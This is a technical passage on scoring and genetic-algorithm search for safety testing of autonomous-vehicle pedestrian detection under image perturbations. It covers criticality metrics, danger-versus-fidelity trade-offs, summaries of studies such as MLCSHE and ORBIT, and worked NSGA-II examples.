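where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the importance of object *i*, and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the overlap between its predicted and true boxes, or 0 if the detector misses it. With a weight of 1 for the pedestrian, 0 for the parked cars and perfect boxes otherwise, the fog scores 18 and the smoke and water 21. The gap is small because the formula treats all frames alike, whereas the frames around 10 m decide whether the car can stop. It also ignores the direction of a misplaced box. A box that puts the pedestrian too far away is usually more dangerous than one that puts them too close.

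Choosing the weights automatically is difficult. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) used simulated traffic accidents to compare several rules for deciding which road users a car must detect. A rule based on time to collision found only 3% of the critical pedestrians, though 99% of those it picked were critical. Another, based on the time between an evasive manoeuvre and a collision, found 97%, but 91% of its alarms were false. The paper's own rule, which allows for pedestrians suddenly changing direction, found 45% with 4% false alarms. The comparison favours this rule, because the labels also assumed that a pedestrian might walk in any direction. The scene in a perturbation test is usually fixed, so marking the important objects by hand is simpler and safer.

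Other measures score danger from the positions and speeds of road users. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, defines time to collision as the shortest time until the predicted positions of two road users coincide, or infinity if they never do. For the car and the standing pedestrian it is *d* / *v*, which gives 1.2 s at 12 m and 0.9 s at 9 m. Time to collision doesn't show whether the car can stop, because that also depends on its brakes. A more informative measure divides the deceleration needed to stop in time, *v*² / (2*d*) for a stationary obstacle, by the deceleration the brakes can provide. If the result is 1 or more, braking cannot prevent the collision.

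A tester who leaves out the 0.2 s reaction time would record a crash as a safe run. At 9 m, the formula gives a required deceleration of 5.56 m/s², or 0.93 of the available 6 m/s², so the crash looks avoidable. But the car covers 2 m before it starts to brake, and subtracting that distance raises the required deceleration to 7.14 m/s² and the ratio to 1.19.

Impact speed has the strongest link with harm, because it indicates how badly the pedestrian could be hurt. The Pedestrian Risk Index, also in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, combines it with a measure of how likely the collision is:

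PRI = ∫ *v*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)² · (*t*<sub>s</sub>(*t*) − *t*<sub>z</sub>(*t*)) d*t*,

where *t*<sub>s</sub> is the time the car needs to stop and *t*<sub>z</sub> the time until it reaches the crossing. The integral covers the period in which the pedestrian would reach the crossing first and the car could no longer stop before it.

| Score | Fog | Smoke and lens water | Is the crash ranked as worse? |
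|---|---|---|---|
| Objects missed, of 150 | 48 | 21 | No |
| Frames without the pedestrian, of 30 | 18 | 21 | Yes, narrowly |
| Time to collision at first detection | 1.2 s | 0.9 s | Yes |
| Required braking, with reaction time | 5 m/s² | 7.14 m/s² | Yes |
| Stopping margin | 1.67 m | −1.33 m | Yes |
| Impact speed | 0 m/s | 4 m/s | Yes |

### Why a yes/no crash score fails

The most direct score is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, but it doesn't show which of the candidates that cause no crash came closest to causing one. If one configuration in 10,000 causes a crash, a random first population of 60 has a 0.6% chance of containing such a configuration. Otherwise every candidate scores 0, so the algorithm chooses parents at random and does no better than random search.

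*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) recommends a score that measures how safe each run was. For example, suppose the detector first reports the pedestrian at 40 m on clean images, at 20 m with smoke, at 25 m with water on the lens and at 9 m with both. The stopping margins are 29.67 m, 9.67 m, 14.67 m and −1.33 m. Smoke alone and water alone each reduce the margin, so selection can favor them.

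Some graded scores also have flat stretches. Impact speed is 0 for every run without a crash, and the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, *d*<sub>min</sub>, is 0 for every run with one. Joining them removes both problems:

*f* = −*d*<sub>min</sub> if there is no collision, and *f* = *v*<sub>i</sub> if there is one.

The score rises towards 0 as the car passes closer to the pedestrian. In a collision, it is positive and increases with the impact speed. Mixing metres with metres per second does no harm if the algorithm only compares candidates by rank. A perturbation that lowers the detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 may still not improve the score, because it may not delay the first detection, even though a little more smoke would hide the pedestrian. Adding a small multiple of *f*<sub>conf</sub> gives such perturbations a better score, so the search can build on them.

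Testers can also derive a score from a written safety rule. For the rule "always stay at least 1.5 m from the vehicle in front", the score is the smallest value of (distance − 1.5) during the run. It is positive if the car keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it, and its size is the margin in metres. Corso and colleagues warn that when a rule involves several quantities, the one with the largest numbers can dominate the result. Testers should therefore put distances, speeds and angles on a common scale first.

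### Trading danger against fidelity

A score that measures only damage drives the search towards unreadable images. Suppose each added intensity level removes a tenth of the detector's remaining confidence, which starts at 0.95, and the detector reports a pedestrian only above 0.5. With eight perturbations, each with a maximum level of 5, the levels can add up to 40. The detector stops reporting the pedestrian at a total of 7, when its confidence falls to 0.45. A person may still see the scene well at that point. But *f*<sub>conf</sub> keeps rising, from 0.50 at a total of 7 to 0.94 at 40, so selection pushes every perturbation to its maximum.

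Scores based on harm have the same weakness. If the image is completely black, the detector finds nothing, the car never brakes and it hits the pedestrian at the full 10 m/s, which is the highest possible score. The search therefore has to take account of fidelity as well. There are several ways to do this. Let *D* be the danger and *S* the fidelity, both scaled from 0 to 1. A weighted sum is

*F*<sub>sum</sub> = *w* *D* + (1 − *w*) *S*,

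with a weight *w* that the tester chooses. An alternative is to take the smaller of the two values,

*F*<sub>min</sub> = min(*D*, *S*).

The tester can also keep the two values separate and look for the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The invented configurations below show how the choices differ.

| Configuration | Danger | Fidelity | Weighted sum, *w* = 0.5 | Minimum | On the Pareto front? |
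|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every effect at maximum | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Smoke and lens water | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Frost and noise | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.40 | No |
| Barely visible noise | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 | 0.05 | Yes |

Smoke with lens water is probably the most useful of these failures, but no choice of weight gives it the highest score under the weighted sum. Its total is always 0.5, and one of the two extreme configurations always reaches at least 0.525. A weighted sum is convenient when the tester knows how much fidelity to give up for a given gain in danger, but testers rarely know this.

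Smoke with lens water scores highest under the minimum, because a high value on one objective cannot make up for a low value on the other. However, the minimum does not change when only the larger value improves. If the danger of that configuration rose from 0.5 to 1, its score would stay at 0.5. The minimum also depends heavily on how the objectives are scaled. A structural similarity score that stays above 0.8 even for badly blurred roads would almost never be the smaller number, and the search would again maximise damage.

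A Pareto search, such as the widely used multi-objective genetic algorithm NSGA-II, needs no weight, and the tester can see from its results how much fidelity is lost with each increase in danger. But the Pareto front also includes the unreadable image, since no other candidate is more dangerous, and the harmless one, since no other is more faithful. The tester has to discard these afterwards or exclude them from the start with a minimum fidelity.

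Corso and colleagues describe two further approaches for finding likely failures. The first subtracts a weighted likelihood from the cost, so the search minimises *c*(*x*) − *λ* *p*(*x*), where *c*(*x*) is the cost, *p*(*x*) is the probability of the disturbance *x* and *λ* is the weight. The second scores a candidate only on its safety until it fails, and then only on its likelihood. Testers can replace likelihood with fidelity in the second approach. The search then looks first for a crash and afterwards for the mildest perturbation that still causes it, so it isn't rewarded for continuing towards a black image.

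Fidelity and likelihood measure different things. Thick fog changes an image greatly but is common in some places, while a faint pattern of altered pixels changes it very little but may never occur naturally. If weather records give a reasonable estimate of how often each condition occurs, likelihood is the better choice for judging risk. Fidelity is mainly useful for ensuring that the image is readable and its label is still correct.

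### A score for pedestrian braking

Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, used a weighted sum to search for collisions between a simulated car and a pedestrian crossing from the right. Baidu Apollo, an autonomous driving platform, controlled the car. The search could change the pedestrian's path, the speeds and colours of the road users, the weather and the time of day. It represented each of these as a number between −1 and 1 and minimised

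*E* = (sum of distances) − (journey length) − 1000 × (number of accidents).

The first term adds up the distances between the car and all other road users at every time step. The journey term favours runs in which the car drives towards its target, since a car that hardly moves will not reveal much. The large factor for accidents is meant to rank crashes above near misses.

The genetic algorithm chose parents in small tournaments and mutated them with a probability of 0.95. It did not use crossover because the researchers thought this could violate the order of the settings in each candidate. With a budget of 200 simulations of about ten seconds each, it found twice as many collisions as random testing. The collisions were also somewhat more varied. The average distance between the lists of settings that produced them ranged from 4.1 to 4.7, compared with 3.2 to 4.2 for random testing.

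The distance term is a doubtful measure of danger because summing the distances can hide a near miss. If a car stays 20 m from a pedestrian for nine steps and comes within 0.5 m in the tenth, the sum is 180.5. A car that stays 15 m away for all ten steps has a sum of 150, so it appears more dangerous. The sum also grows with the length of the run, and over 100 steps at 15 m it reaches 1,500, which is more than the bonus for an accident. Using the smallest distance during the run instead would avoid both problems.

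The experiment also provides little evidence about perception, because Apollo received the true positions of the road users directly from the simulator, so fog and darkness could not hide the pedestrian from it. Any faults the search exposed were in how the car reacted. Many of the collisions did not recur when the researchers repeated the run with identical settings, mainly because Apollo's behavior varies between runs. A high score from a single run may therefore be luck, so averaging several runs is worthwhile for the best candidates. The results still support guided search with a graded score, but only for one crossing and one driving system.

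### Searching for the boundary between safe and unsafe

A tester may want to know where danger begins rather than which case is most dangerous. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for finding this boundary, called MLCSHE. It searches for combinations of a traffic scenario and a detector's behaviour close to the boundary, so that a safety monitor can recognise them while the car is driving.

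MLCSHE replaces the detector's output with invented objects instead of perturbing images. Each object has a class and set times and positions at which it appears and disappears. A scenario has seven settings, such as the weather and pedestrian density, and each of up to two invented objects has eleven, which makes 29 in total. A run is unsafe if the car comes within 1.5 m of the vehicle in front. The results show which detector errors would be dangerous, and a perturbation search can then try to produce those errors with fog or blur.

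Nearly identical runs can end differently, for instance because pedestrians in the simulator move at random. Sharifi and colleagues therefore define the boundary by probability. They call a region unsafe if the share of unsafe cases in it exceeds a threshold *p*<sub>th</sub>. To score a case, MLCSHE looks at all the simulated cases within a fixed distance of it and estimates

*p̂* = (unsafe cases nearby) / (all simulated cases nearby).

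It then calculates a confidence interval for this share, from a lower limit *L* to an upper limit *U*, and uses the limit farther from the threshold:

fitness = max(|*U* − *p*<sub>th</sub>|, |*L* − *p*<sub>th</sub>|) / max(*p*<sub>th</sub>, 1 − *p*<sub>th</sub>).

The search minimises this value. With a threshold of 0.05, a case with an interval of 0.1 ± 0.05 scores 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105. A case with an interval of 0.5 ± 0.1 is more dangerous, but it scores 0.55 / 0.95 = 0.579 and is therefore farther from the boundary.

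The search uses co-evolution, with scenarios and detector outputs evolving in separate populations. Neither a scenario nor a detector output can be scored alone, so the algorithm pairs each scenario with several detector outputs, simulates the pairs and gives the scenario its best result. It scores detector outputs the same way. The partners come from a small archive of good and varied members of each population. Two smaller searches should be easier than one search over all 29 settings.

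The researchers compared MLCSHE with a standard genetic algorithm and random search. All three used the same fitness function, a threshold of 0.1 and a budget of 1,300 simulations, and each ran ten times. The driving system was Pylot, running in the CARLA simulator. The table gives the average number of distinct cases whose fitness was below each cutoff. Two cases counted as distinct if they differed by more than 10% of the greatest possible distance.

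| Fitness cutoff | Random search | Standard genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.15 | 5.1 | 82.8 | 247.5 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

Only the standard genetic algorithm found any cases at 0.03, the strictest cutoff at which any method succeeded. At 0.05 it was level with MLCSHE, and at looser cutoffs MLCSHE was far ahead. Requiring larger differences between cases reduced all the counts but left MLCSHE in the lead from 0.05 upwards. With a required difference of 30% and a cutoff of 0.10, MLCSHE found 17.9 cases, the genetic algorithm 8.0 and random search 0.4. MLCSHE was also still finding new cases when the budget ran out, whereas the genetic algorithm had levelled off early.

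The fitness formula makes the results at the two loosest cutoffs hard to interpret. If all the cases in a neighbourhood are safe, the confidence interval's lower limit is 0 and its upper limit falls as the number of cases grows. With 95% intervals, ten safe cases give a fitness of 0.197, and thirteen give 0.142. Some of the "boundary" cases at 0.20 and 0.15 may therefore lie in regions where nothing went wrong. This cannot happen at 0.10, because a case needs at least one unsafe neighbour to qualify, so MLCSHE's lead at that cutoff is better evidence.

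The formula also puts random search at a disadvantage. Random cases lie far apart in 29 dimensions, and an isolated safe case scores 0.77 wherever it is, because the interval around a single result is so wide. The two evolutionary methods produce clusters of similar cases, which makes the intervals narrower. The settings may also have affected the results. Sharifi and colleagues tuned MLCSHE on two benchmark problems but gave the genetic algorithm textbook values, including a mutation rate of only 0.01. They report that the genetic algorithm did worse with a higher rate in preliminary trials. The experiment supports using co-evolution to find many varied cases near the boundary, and an ordinary genetic algorithm to examine a small part of that boundary closely.

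### Scoring without ground truth

All the scores so far depend on knowing what is really in the scene. When the simulator cannot supply this, the tester has to look for signs of error in the model's behaviour. ORBIT, the method in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, offers four scores that do this. The paper uses it to test a network that labels sand, soil and rocks in images of Mars. Below, *P*(*x*) is the network's prediction for image *x*.

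| Score | Formula | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping | overlap(mirrored *P*(*x*), *P*(mirrored *x*)) | Low overlap |
| Noise | overlap(*P*(*x*), *P*(*x* + noise)) | Low overlap |
| Surprise | distance from the network's activations for *x* to the nearest ones for a training image | Large distance |
| Dropout | variance of the prediction over five runs with random neurons switched off, averaged over all pixels | High variance |

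The flipping score is based on the argument that if a network labels a landscape and its mirror image differently, at least one answer must be wrong. The network first has to be able to handle mirrored images, so the researchers trained it on them for 20 more epochs. They did the same with noisy images for the noise score. Neither score can detect a mistake that the network makes in both versions of an image, such as overlooking the same rock, because the predictions still agree.

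ORBIT pairs each score with a second objective that favours images unlike those already found, and optimises both with NSGA-II. It excludes irrelevant images, such as those where the sky fills at least 70% of the picture, by giving them a fixed bad score of 2. A perturbation test could exclude unreadable images in the same way.

The researchers compared the four scores with their earlier method DESIGNATE, which uses the true labels, and with random generation. They ran each method ten times, and the evolutionary searches used 100 generations of 12 candidates. A lower overlap between the network's predictions and the true labels means that the method found images on which the network did worse.

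| Method | Median overlap | Overlap at the 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Surprise | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Dropout | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| DESIGNATE, with true labels | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Random | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Flipping, noise and surprise did about as well as the score with true labels, while dropout was hardly better than chance. One possible reason is that ORBIT minimises its scores, and the published formulas for surprise and dropout are lowest for familiar images and confident predictions. A tester using them in a minimising search would need to reverse their sign. The searches also produced more varied images than random generation, largely because they stored only images that differed from one another by a set amount.

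Further training on images from the flipping search raised the network's median overlap on real Mars photographs from 0.44 to 0.50. Images from DESIGNATE raised it to 0.53, random images to 0.49, and more training on the original data alone to 0.47. The flipping search's advantage over random images was clearer on the photographs where overlap was lowest. At the 5th percentile, overlap rose from 0.01 to 0.20 with images from the flipping search and to 0.11 with random images. These results come from a single network, and none of the scores reflects whether an error would endanger the rover.

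Perturbation testers need such scores less often than testers who generate new scenes, because the clean image's label usually still applies to the perturbed image. Even without labels, testers can compare the model's predictions for the perturbed and clean images, as the noise score does. This works only if the prediction for the clean image was correct.

### Neuron coverage and surprise as proxies

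Some test tools don't score errors at all and instead look for inputs that exercise new parts of the network. Neuron coverage is the best-known measure. For a set of test images *T* and a network with *N* neurons, it is

coverage(*T*) = (number of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one image in *T*) / *N*.

The idea of neuron coverage comes from conventional software testing, where a line of code that no test has run could contain an undiscovered fault. If 700 of 1,000 neurons have been active so far and a new configuration activates five more, coverage rises from 70% to 70.5%, and the search keeps the configuration whether or not the detector still finds the pedestrian.

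Surprise measures how far the network's activations for an image are from its activations for the training images, as in ORBIT. Surprise coverage extends this to a set of tests by dividing the range of surprise values into intervals and counting how many the tests have reached. A good set therefore includes images ranging from familiar to very strange.

Neuron coverage and surprise need no labels and no simulation of the car, and they provide a graded score even when the model makes no errors. They can also keep a search from returning many versions of the same failure. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, the evidence is stronger for surprise than for neuron coverage. In one experiment with test sets of equal size, surprise coverage rose with the share of error-causing images. Neuron coverage did not, but it rose with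 the number of different classes in the set, so it seems to reflect variety more than faults.

The case against neuron coverage is strong. Guo and colleagues report that researchers found no significant correlation on natural images between coverage based on neuron outputs and the rate of misclassification. Earlier successes came largely from the adversarial changes that the tools made to the images, rather than from the coverage measure that guided them. Other experiments found that raising coverage can make images less natural and has little connection with robustness, and that attacks that directly maximise the model's error find more failures. Both measures also require access to the network's internals.

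Results for surprise are also mixed. In one comparison, it placed error-causing images earlier in a test queue than measures of the model's uncertainty did, but two others found uncertainty more useful overall than coverage measures. A basic objection to using surprise as a measure of danger is that networks classify many unfamiliar images correctly, as Guérin and colleagues showed. A search that maximises surprise may therefore use its budget on strange but harmless images, and it will tend to select high intensity levels for the same reason that a pure damage score does.

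In a perturbation search, both measures work better in a supporting role. A tester can use the stopping margin or impact speed as the main score, and use surprise to choose between equally dangerous configurations or to keep the population varied. If simulating every candidate would take too much compute, a faster proxy can also select which ones to simulate. The tester should then simulate a random sample of the rejected candidates to estimate how many dangerous ones the proxy missed.

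## Encoding perturbations and running the genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm combines and alters configurations by simple rules, so the tester must first write each configuration as a list of values. This encoding determines which mixtures the search can reach and whether a small change to the values makes a small change to the image.

### Three ways to encode a configuration

The table shows how three encodings represent smoke at level 3 together with darkness at level 2, when the tester has chosen four effects: smoke, blur, darkness and lens water.

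| Encoding | Smoke at 3 with darkness at 2 | What it can express | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of levels | (3, 0, 2, 0) | Any mixture, in a fixed order | Random vectors contain too many effects |
| Ordered list of variable length | [smoke 3, darkness 2] | Any mixture, in any order | Crossover can repeat or lose effects |
| Type-plus-intensity pair | Not possible, only (smoke, 3) or (darkness, 2) | One effect at a time | Types have no natural order |

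The vector gives every effect its own position. Any row of levels from 0 to 5 is a valid configuration, so crossover and mutation need few special rules. Raising the smoke level from 2 to 3, for example, makes the smoke slightly thicker. The number of levels can differ between positions. In the SiMOOD tool, Ferreira and colleagues used 15 categories of effect with 175 settings in total, counting "no effect" as a setting in each category. A 15-position vector can therefore represent up to about 10<sup>16</sup> mixtures.

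Filling the vectors at random switches on too many effects. If all six levels are equally likely, an effect is absent only one time in six, so a random vector for 15 effects has an average of 12.5 active. Most of the first population would then produce unreadable images. The tester can avoid this by first choosing a random number of active effects, say one to three, and then randomly choosing the effects and their levels.

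An ordered list contains only the active effects, in the order the software applies them. It is useful when the order is uncertain, for example because a camera's software may sharpen an image before or after compressing it. However, crossover can duplicate an effect. Suppose the algorithm cuts [smoke 3, darkness 2] and [darkness 2, blur 1, lens water 4] after the first entry and swaps the ends. One child is [smoke 3, blur 1, lens water 4], but the other is [darkness 2, darkness 2], which darkens the image twice. If the cuts can fall at different places in the two parents, lists also tend to grow, because an extra effect usually does more damage. A simpler way to search over orders is to keep the vector and add a second row with a number between 0 and 1 for each effect. The software applies the effects in increasing order of these numbers, so any two rows produce valid children.

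A type-plus-intensity pair cannot represent a mixture, so a search that uses it will never find smoke combined with water on the lens. But the pair keeps the search space small, which leaves more of the budget for varying the scene. PerturbationDrive does this by adding a road to the pair.

### Why an unordered type hinders the search

A perturbation's type is a name, not a quantity like its level. Suppose the tester numbers the types smoke = 1, blur = 2, darkness = 3 and lens water = 4. A crossover that averages the parents' values turns smoke (1) and darkness (3) into blur (2), which resembles neither. A mutation that adds 1 to the type replaces heavy smoke with heavy blur. In both cases, the child loses the effect that made its parents dangerous, so the scores of earlier candidates don't help much in choosing what to try next.

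Leonhard and colleagues solved this by numbering the perturbation types according to the harm they do. They ran 2,450 scenarios, combining 49 perturbations, five levels and ten roads, in the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. They then sorted the perturbations by average failure rate, counting lane departures and changes in speed. Adding 1 to a type's number therefore gives a perturbation that does similar harm on average, so numerical crossover and mutation make more sense.

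This ranking is limited because it comes from a single driving model, DAVE-2, and a different model can change the order completely, as the results for SegFormer showed. Even for DAVE-2, an average can be misleading. In the earlier experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues, snow caused failures in 70% of runs in Udacity and 4% in Donkey Car, while black splatter caused failures in 42% and 34%. Their averages are 37% and 38%, so snow and splatter would rank side by side despite their very different results.

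The most damaging types of perturbation may also be the least realistic. Lecture slides from fortiss (2026), a Munich research institute involved in PerturbationDrive, list false colour and phase scrambling as the most effective perturbations across two simulators. Road cameras rarely produce either, so a search that favours the most effective perturbations may increasingly select images that the car will never encounter.

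With a poor ranking, the search can still reach every perturbation, but it loses the trend in fitness that is supposed to guide it. Producing a good ranking takes 2,450 runs, or about 41 hours at one minute per run. A tester could instead run the actual model with every type at one middle level on two roads, which takes 98 runs. The tester could also drop the numbers and have crossover swap whole types between parents, while mutation replaces a type with another from the same group, such as one kind of blur with another. The vector of levels needs no ranking because each type has its own position. To check whether a ranking helps, the tester can repeat the search with the types numbered at random and compare the failures found.

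### The algorithm step by step

The steps below assume a vector of levels unless they mention another encoding.

1. Sample the first population. Random configurations are the usual choice and favour no particular kind of failure. The Deeper tool in *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* starts from a set of good candidates instead, which can save time but may keep the search close to them. If most of the first configurations already cause a crash, the levels are probably too high. If all of them receive the same score, selection has nothing to work with.

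2. Evaluate each candidate. Testing a configuration on one scene is cheap, while testing it on several shows whether the effect is general. If high scores often disappear when the tester repeats a run, each candidate needs several runs, which uses more of the budget.

3. Select the parents. In tournament selection, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them. It uses only their ranks. Larger tournaments favour the best candidate more strongly: with 20 candidates and 20 tournaments, it wins about two if each tournament has two entrants, but four or five if each has five. Choosing parents in proportion to their scores barely distinguishes 0.90 from 0.91, and fails with negative scores. If almost every candidate soon descends from the same parent, selection is too strong.

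4. Recombine the parents. Single-point crossover cuts both parents at the same position and swaps the ends, which tends to keep neighbouring positions together. Uniform crossover takes each position from either parent at random, so it doesn't matter how the tester arranged the effects. If children usually score worse than both their parents, crossover is destroying useful combinations.

5. Mutate the children. Creep mutation moves a level up or down by a small step and is good for refining a configuration. A random reset can switch on a missing effect at any strength, which is better for exploring. With *n* positions, a mutation probability of 1/*n* per position changes about one value per child. If the rate is too low, an effect can disappear from the whole population and never return. If it is too high, children resemble their parents so little that the search does no better than random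 testing.

6. Repair invalid values. If mutation raises a level from 5 to 6, the algorithm can cut it back to 5 or reflect it to 4. Cutting back is simpler but makes the maximum level more common. In an ordered list, the algorithm can delete the second copy of an effect. When repair turns many different children into the same configuration, the crossover or mutation rule needs changing.

7. Skip duplicates. The algorithm keeps a table of tested configurations and mutates a child again if it is already there. Ferreira and colleagues checked SiMOOD for this problem by counting unique configurations under different population sizes and numbers of generations. A rising share of duplicates is an early sign that the population has lost its diversity.

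8. Replace the old population. The choice is between keeping the best of the children only, known as a (*μ*, *λ*) scheme, and keeping the best of parents and children together, a (*μ* + *λ*) scheme. Here *μ* is the number of survivors and *λ* the number of children. The combined scheme never loses its best candidate, but it can also preserve a lucky score indefinitely. If one candidate stays on top for many generations, the tester should run it again.

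9. Stop. The algorithm can stop when the budget runs out, when the score has not improved for a set number of generations, or when it has found enough distinct failures. A fixed budget makes comparison with random search easiest. If 40 of 50 reported failures are smoke with lens water at slightly different levels, the search has found one failure many times, and running it longer will probably add more copies.

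Population sizes from the optimisation literature are often too large for simulated driving. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) evaluated 25,000 candidates per run on mathematical test problems in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, the paper that introduced NSGA-II. At one simulation per minute, a run of that size would take more than 17 days.

Small populations save time but lose variety quickly. In a random population of 10, a given level has a 16% chance of being missing from a given position. With 15 effects at six levels each, about 15 of the 90 possible values are therefore absent from the start. Swapping positions between parents cannot create these values, so only mutation can introduce them. In a population of 50, the chance that a value is missing falls to about 0.01%.

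### One generation by hand

The vector in this example lists smoke, blur, darkness and lens water, in that order. With only four effects, a tester could run every mixture, but the steps are the same for longer vectors. The score is the distance at which the detector first reports the pedestrian, and a shorter distance is more dangerous. As in the earlier braking example, the car needs 10.33 m to stop. All the detection distances are invented.

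The first population contains A, B, C and D, whose configurations and scores are in the table below. The algorithm holds two tournaments of two: A beats C, and B beats D. It then cuts A and B after the second position and swaps the ends:

(3, 0 | 2, 0) and (0, 1 | 2, 4) → (3, 0, 2, 4) and (0, 1, 2, 0).

Mutation leaves the first child, E, unchanged and lowers the darkness in the second child from 2 to 1, which gives F = (0, 1, 1, 0). The algorithm tests both children and keeps the four most dangerous of the six candidates.

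| Candidate | Configuration | First detection (invented) | Does the car stop in time? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 2, 0) | 18 m | Yes | Yes |
| B | (0, 1, 2, 4) | 15 m | Yes | Yes |
| C | (1, 4, 0, 0) | 27 m | Yes | Yes |
| D | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 38 m | Yes | No |
| E | (3, 0, 2, 4) | 9 m | No | Yes |
| F | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 34 m | Yes | No |

E combines the smoke from A with the lens water from B and causes a crash that neither parent caused. Smoke and lens water are at opposite ends of the vector, so any of the three possible cuts would have brought them together. If they had been next to each other, only one of the three cuts would have done so. Uniform crossover would have put both effects into one of the two children half the time, whatever their positions.

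Mutation alone would probably have taken longer. A random reset of one position in A has a 1 in 20 chance of setting the lens water to 4. Creep mutation in single steps would have to raise it four times, and each intermediate candidate would have to survive selection.

The example also shows how the population loses diversity. E now wins every tournament it enters, except against a copy of itself. Its children may also make the car crash, with smoke at 4 or darkness at 1, and such variants can fill the population after a few generations. C's combination of heavy blur and light smoke will then be lost, even if adding one more effect would have made it dangerous.

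### When recombination helps

Crossover works best when each parent contains a harmful part and the parts add up. The hazardous mixture that SiMOOD found is an example, but Ferreira and colleagues tested only one detector, YOLO v6, on variations of one fixed scenario, so their result gives little idea of how common such mixtures are.

Some effects cancel each other. If one parent makes the image too dark and the other makes it too bright, a child that inherits both changes may look almost normal and score worse than either parent. A search with many opposing effects will waste a large share of its crossovers.

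The order of two effects can also determine whether they add up. If a blur filter replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block, it reduces random noise already in the image to a third of its original strength, provided the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Noise added after the blur keeps its full strength. In an ordered list, crossover can therefore keep both effects but reverse their order, so that the model no longer fails. Applying the effects in a fixed order prevents this.

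Crossover works less well when a failure depends on a precise relation between settings. Suppose a pedestrian's coat blends into the background only when the levels of smoke and brightness add up to 5. The configurations (4, 1) and (1, 4) both hide the pedestrian, but swapping their second values gives (4, 4) and (1, 1), which do not.

Deb and colleagues reproduced this difficulty mathematically by making each objective depend on combinations of variables. To improve a candidate, the algorithm must then change all its variables together in a particular way, but ordinary crossover treats them one at a time. NSGA-II came closer to the best solutions than two competing algorithms, but even after 500 generations with a population of 100, it found only some solutions near them.

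A short trial can show which situation applies. The tester can run ten pairs of effects, first separately and then together, and count how often the combination is worse than either effect alone. Running the search with and without crossover on the same budget is a more direct test but takes more computation. If crossover doesn't help, the search can rely on mutation, as Ebadi and colleagues did for pedestrian crossings. It can also use covariance matrix adaptation, the evolution strategy behind CMA-Search, which learns from good candidates which numerical settings to change together.

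### NSGA-II on four candidates

In the example generation, the most dangerous candidates survived regardless of how unreadable their images were. NSGA-II treats danger and fidelity as separate objectives. It pools parents with children, sorts them into fronts and fills the next population starting from the best front. The table shows this selection for parents A and B and children E and F, with room for two survivors. The fidelity values are also invented.

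| Candidate | First detection | Fidelity | Dominated by | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 m | 0.50 | B | 2 |
| B | 15 m | 0.55 | None | 1 |
| E | 9 m | 0.35 | None | 1 |
| F | 34 m | 0.80 | None | 1 |

The Pareto front is based on dominance. B dominates A because it delays detection more and its image has higher fidelity. E is more dangerous than B, but its image has lower fidelity, so neither dominates the other.

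For each candidate, the algorithm counts how many others dominate it and lists the ones that it dominates. B, E and F have a count of 0 and form the first front, which is the Pareto front of this group. The algorithm then goes through their lists and subtracts 1 from the count of each candidate there. A's count falls from 1 to 0, so A forms the second front. In a larger population, the algorithm repeats this until every candidate belongs to a front.

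The first front has three members for two places, so NSGA-II compares their crowding distances, which measure how far each candidate is from its neighbours on the same front. The two ends of the front, E and F, automatically receive an infinite distance. For a candidate in between, the algorithm takes the gap between its two neighbours on each objective, divides it by the full range of that objective, and adds the results. B's neighbours are E and F, so its distance is

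(34 − 9) / 25 + (0.80 − 0.35) / 0.45 = 2.

E and F survive, and B does not. This is a poor result for a safety test, because F is almost harmless while B nearly caused a crash. It happens only because the population is so small. In a population of 100, keeping the ends of the front would take up very few places.

Crowding distance becomes more useful when several candidates lie between the ends of the front. Suppose the group also contains G = (0, 1, 2, 3), which is similar to B, with detection at 16 m and a fidelity of 0.57. B's distance falls to 7/25 + 0.22/0.45 = 0.77, and G's is 19/25 + 0.25/0.45 = 1.32. If there are three places, E, F and G survive, so the algorithm drops one of the two similar candidates, B, and keeps the front spread out.

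NSGA-II chooses parents in tournaments of two. The candidate from the better front wins, and crowding distance breaks ties. Deb and colleagues compared it with two competing algorithms on nine unconstrained mathematical problems. It spread its solutions more evenly on all nine and came closer to the best possible front on seven. They also made the sorting much faster, but the speedup hardly matters when every candidate needs a one-minute simulation.

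A minimum fidelity can keep out unreadable images. Deb and colleagues handle such limits with a simple rule that always ranks a valid candidate above an invalid one, and ranks the invalid candidate closer to the limit higher than one further away. The rule needs no penalty weight, and it leads an invalid population back towards readable images. But a minimum of 0.4 would rank E behind A, B and F, although E is the only one that causes a crash. If a person can still see the pedestrian in E's image, that minimum is too strict.

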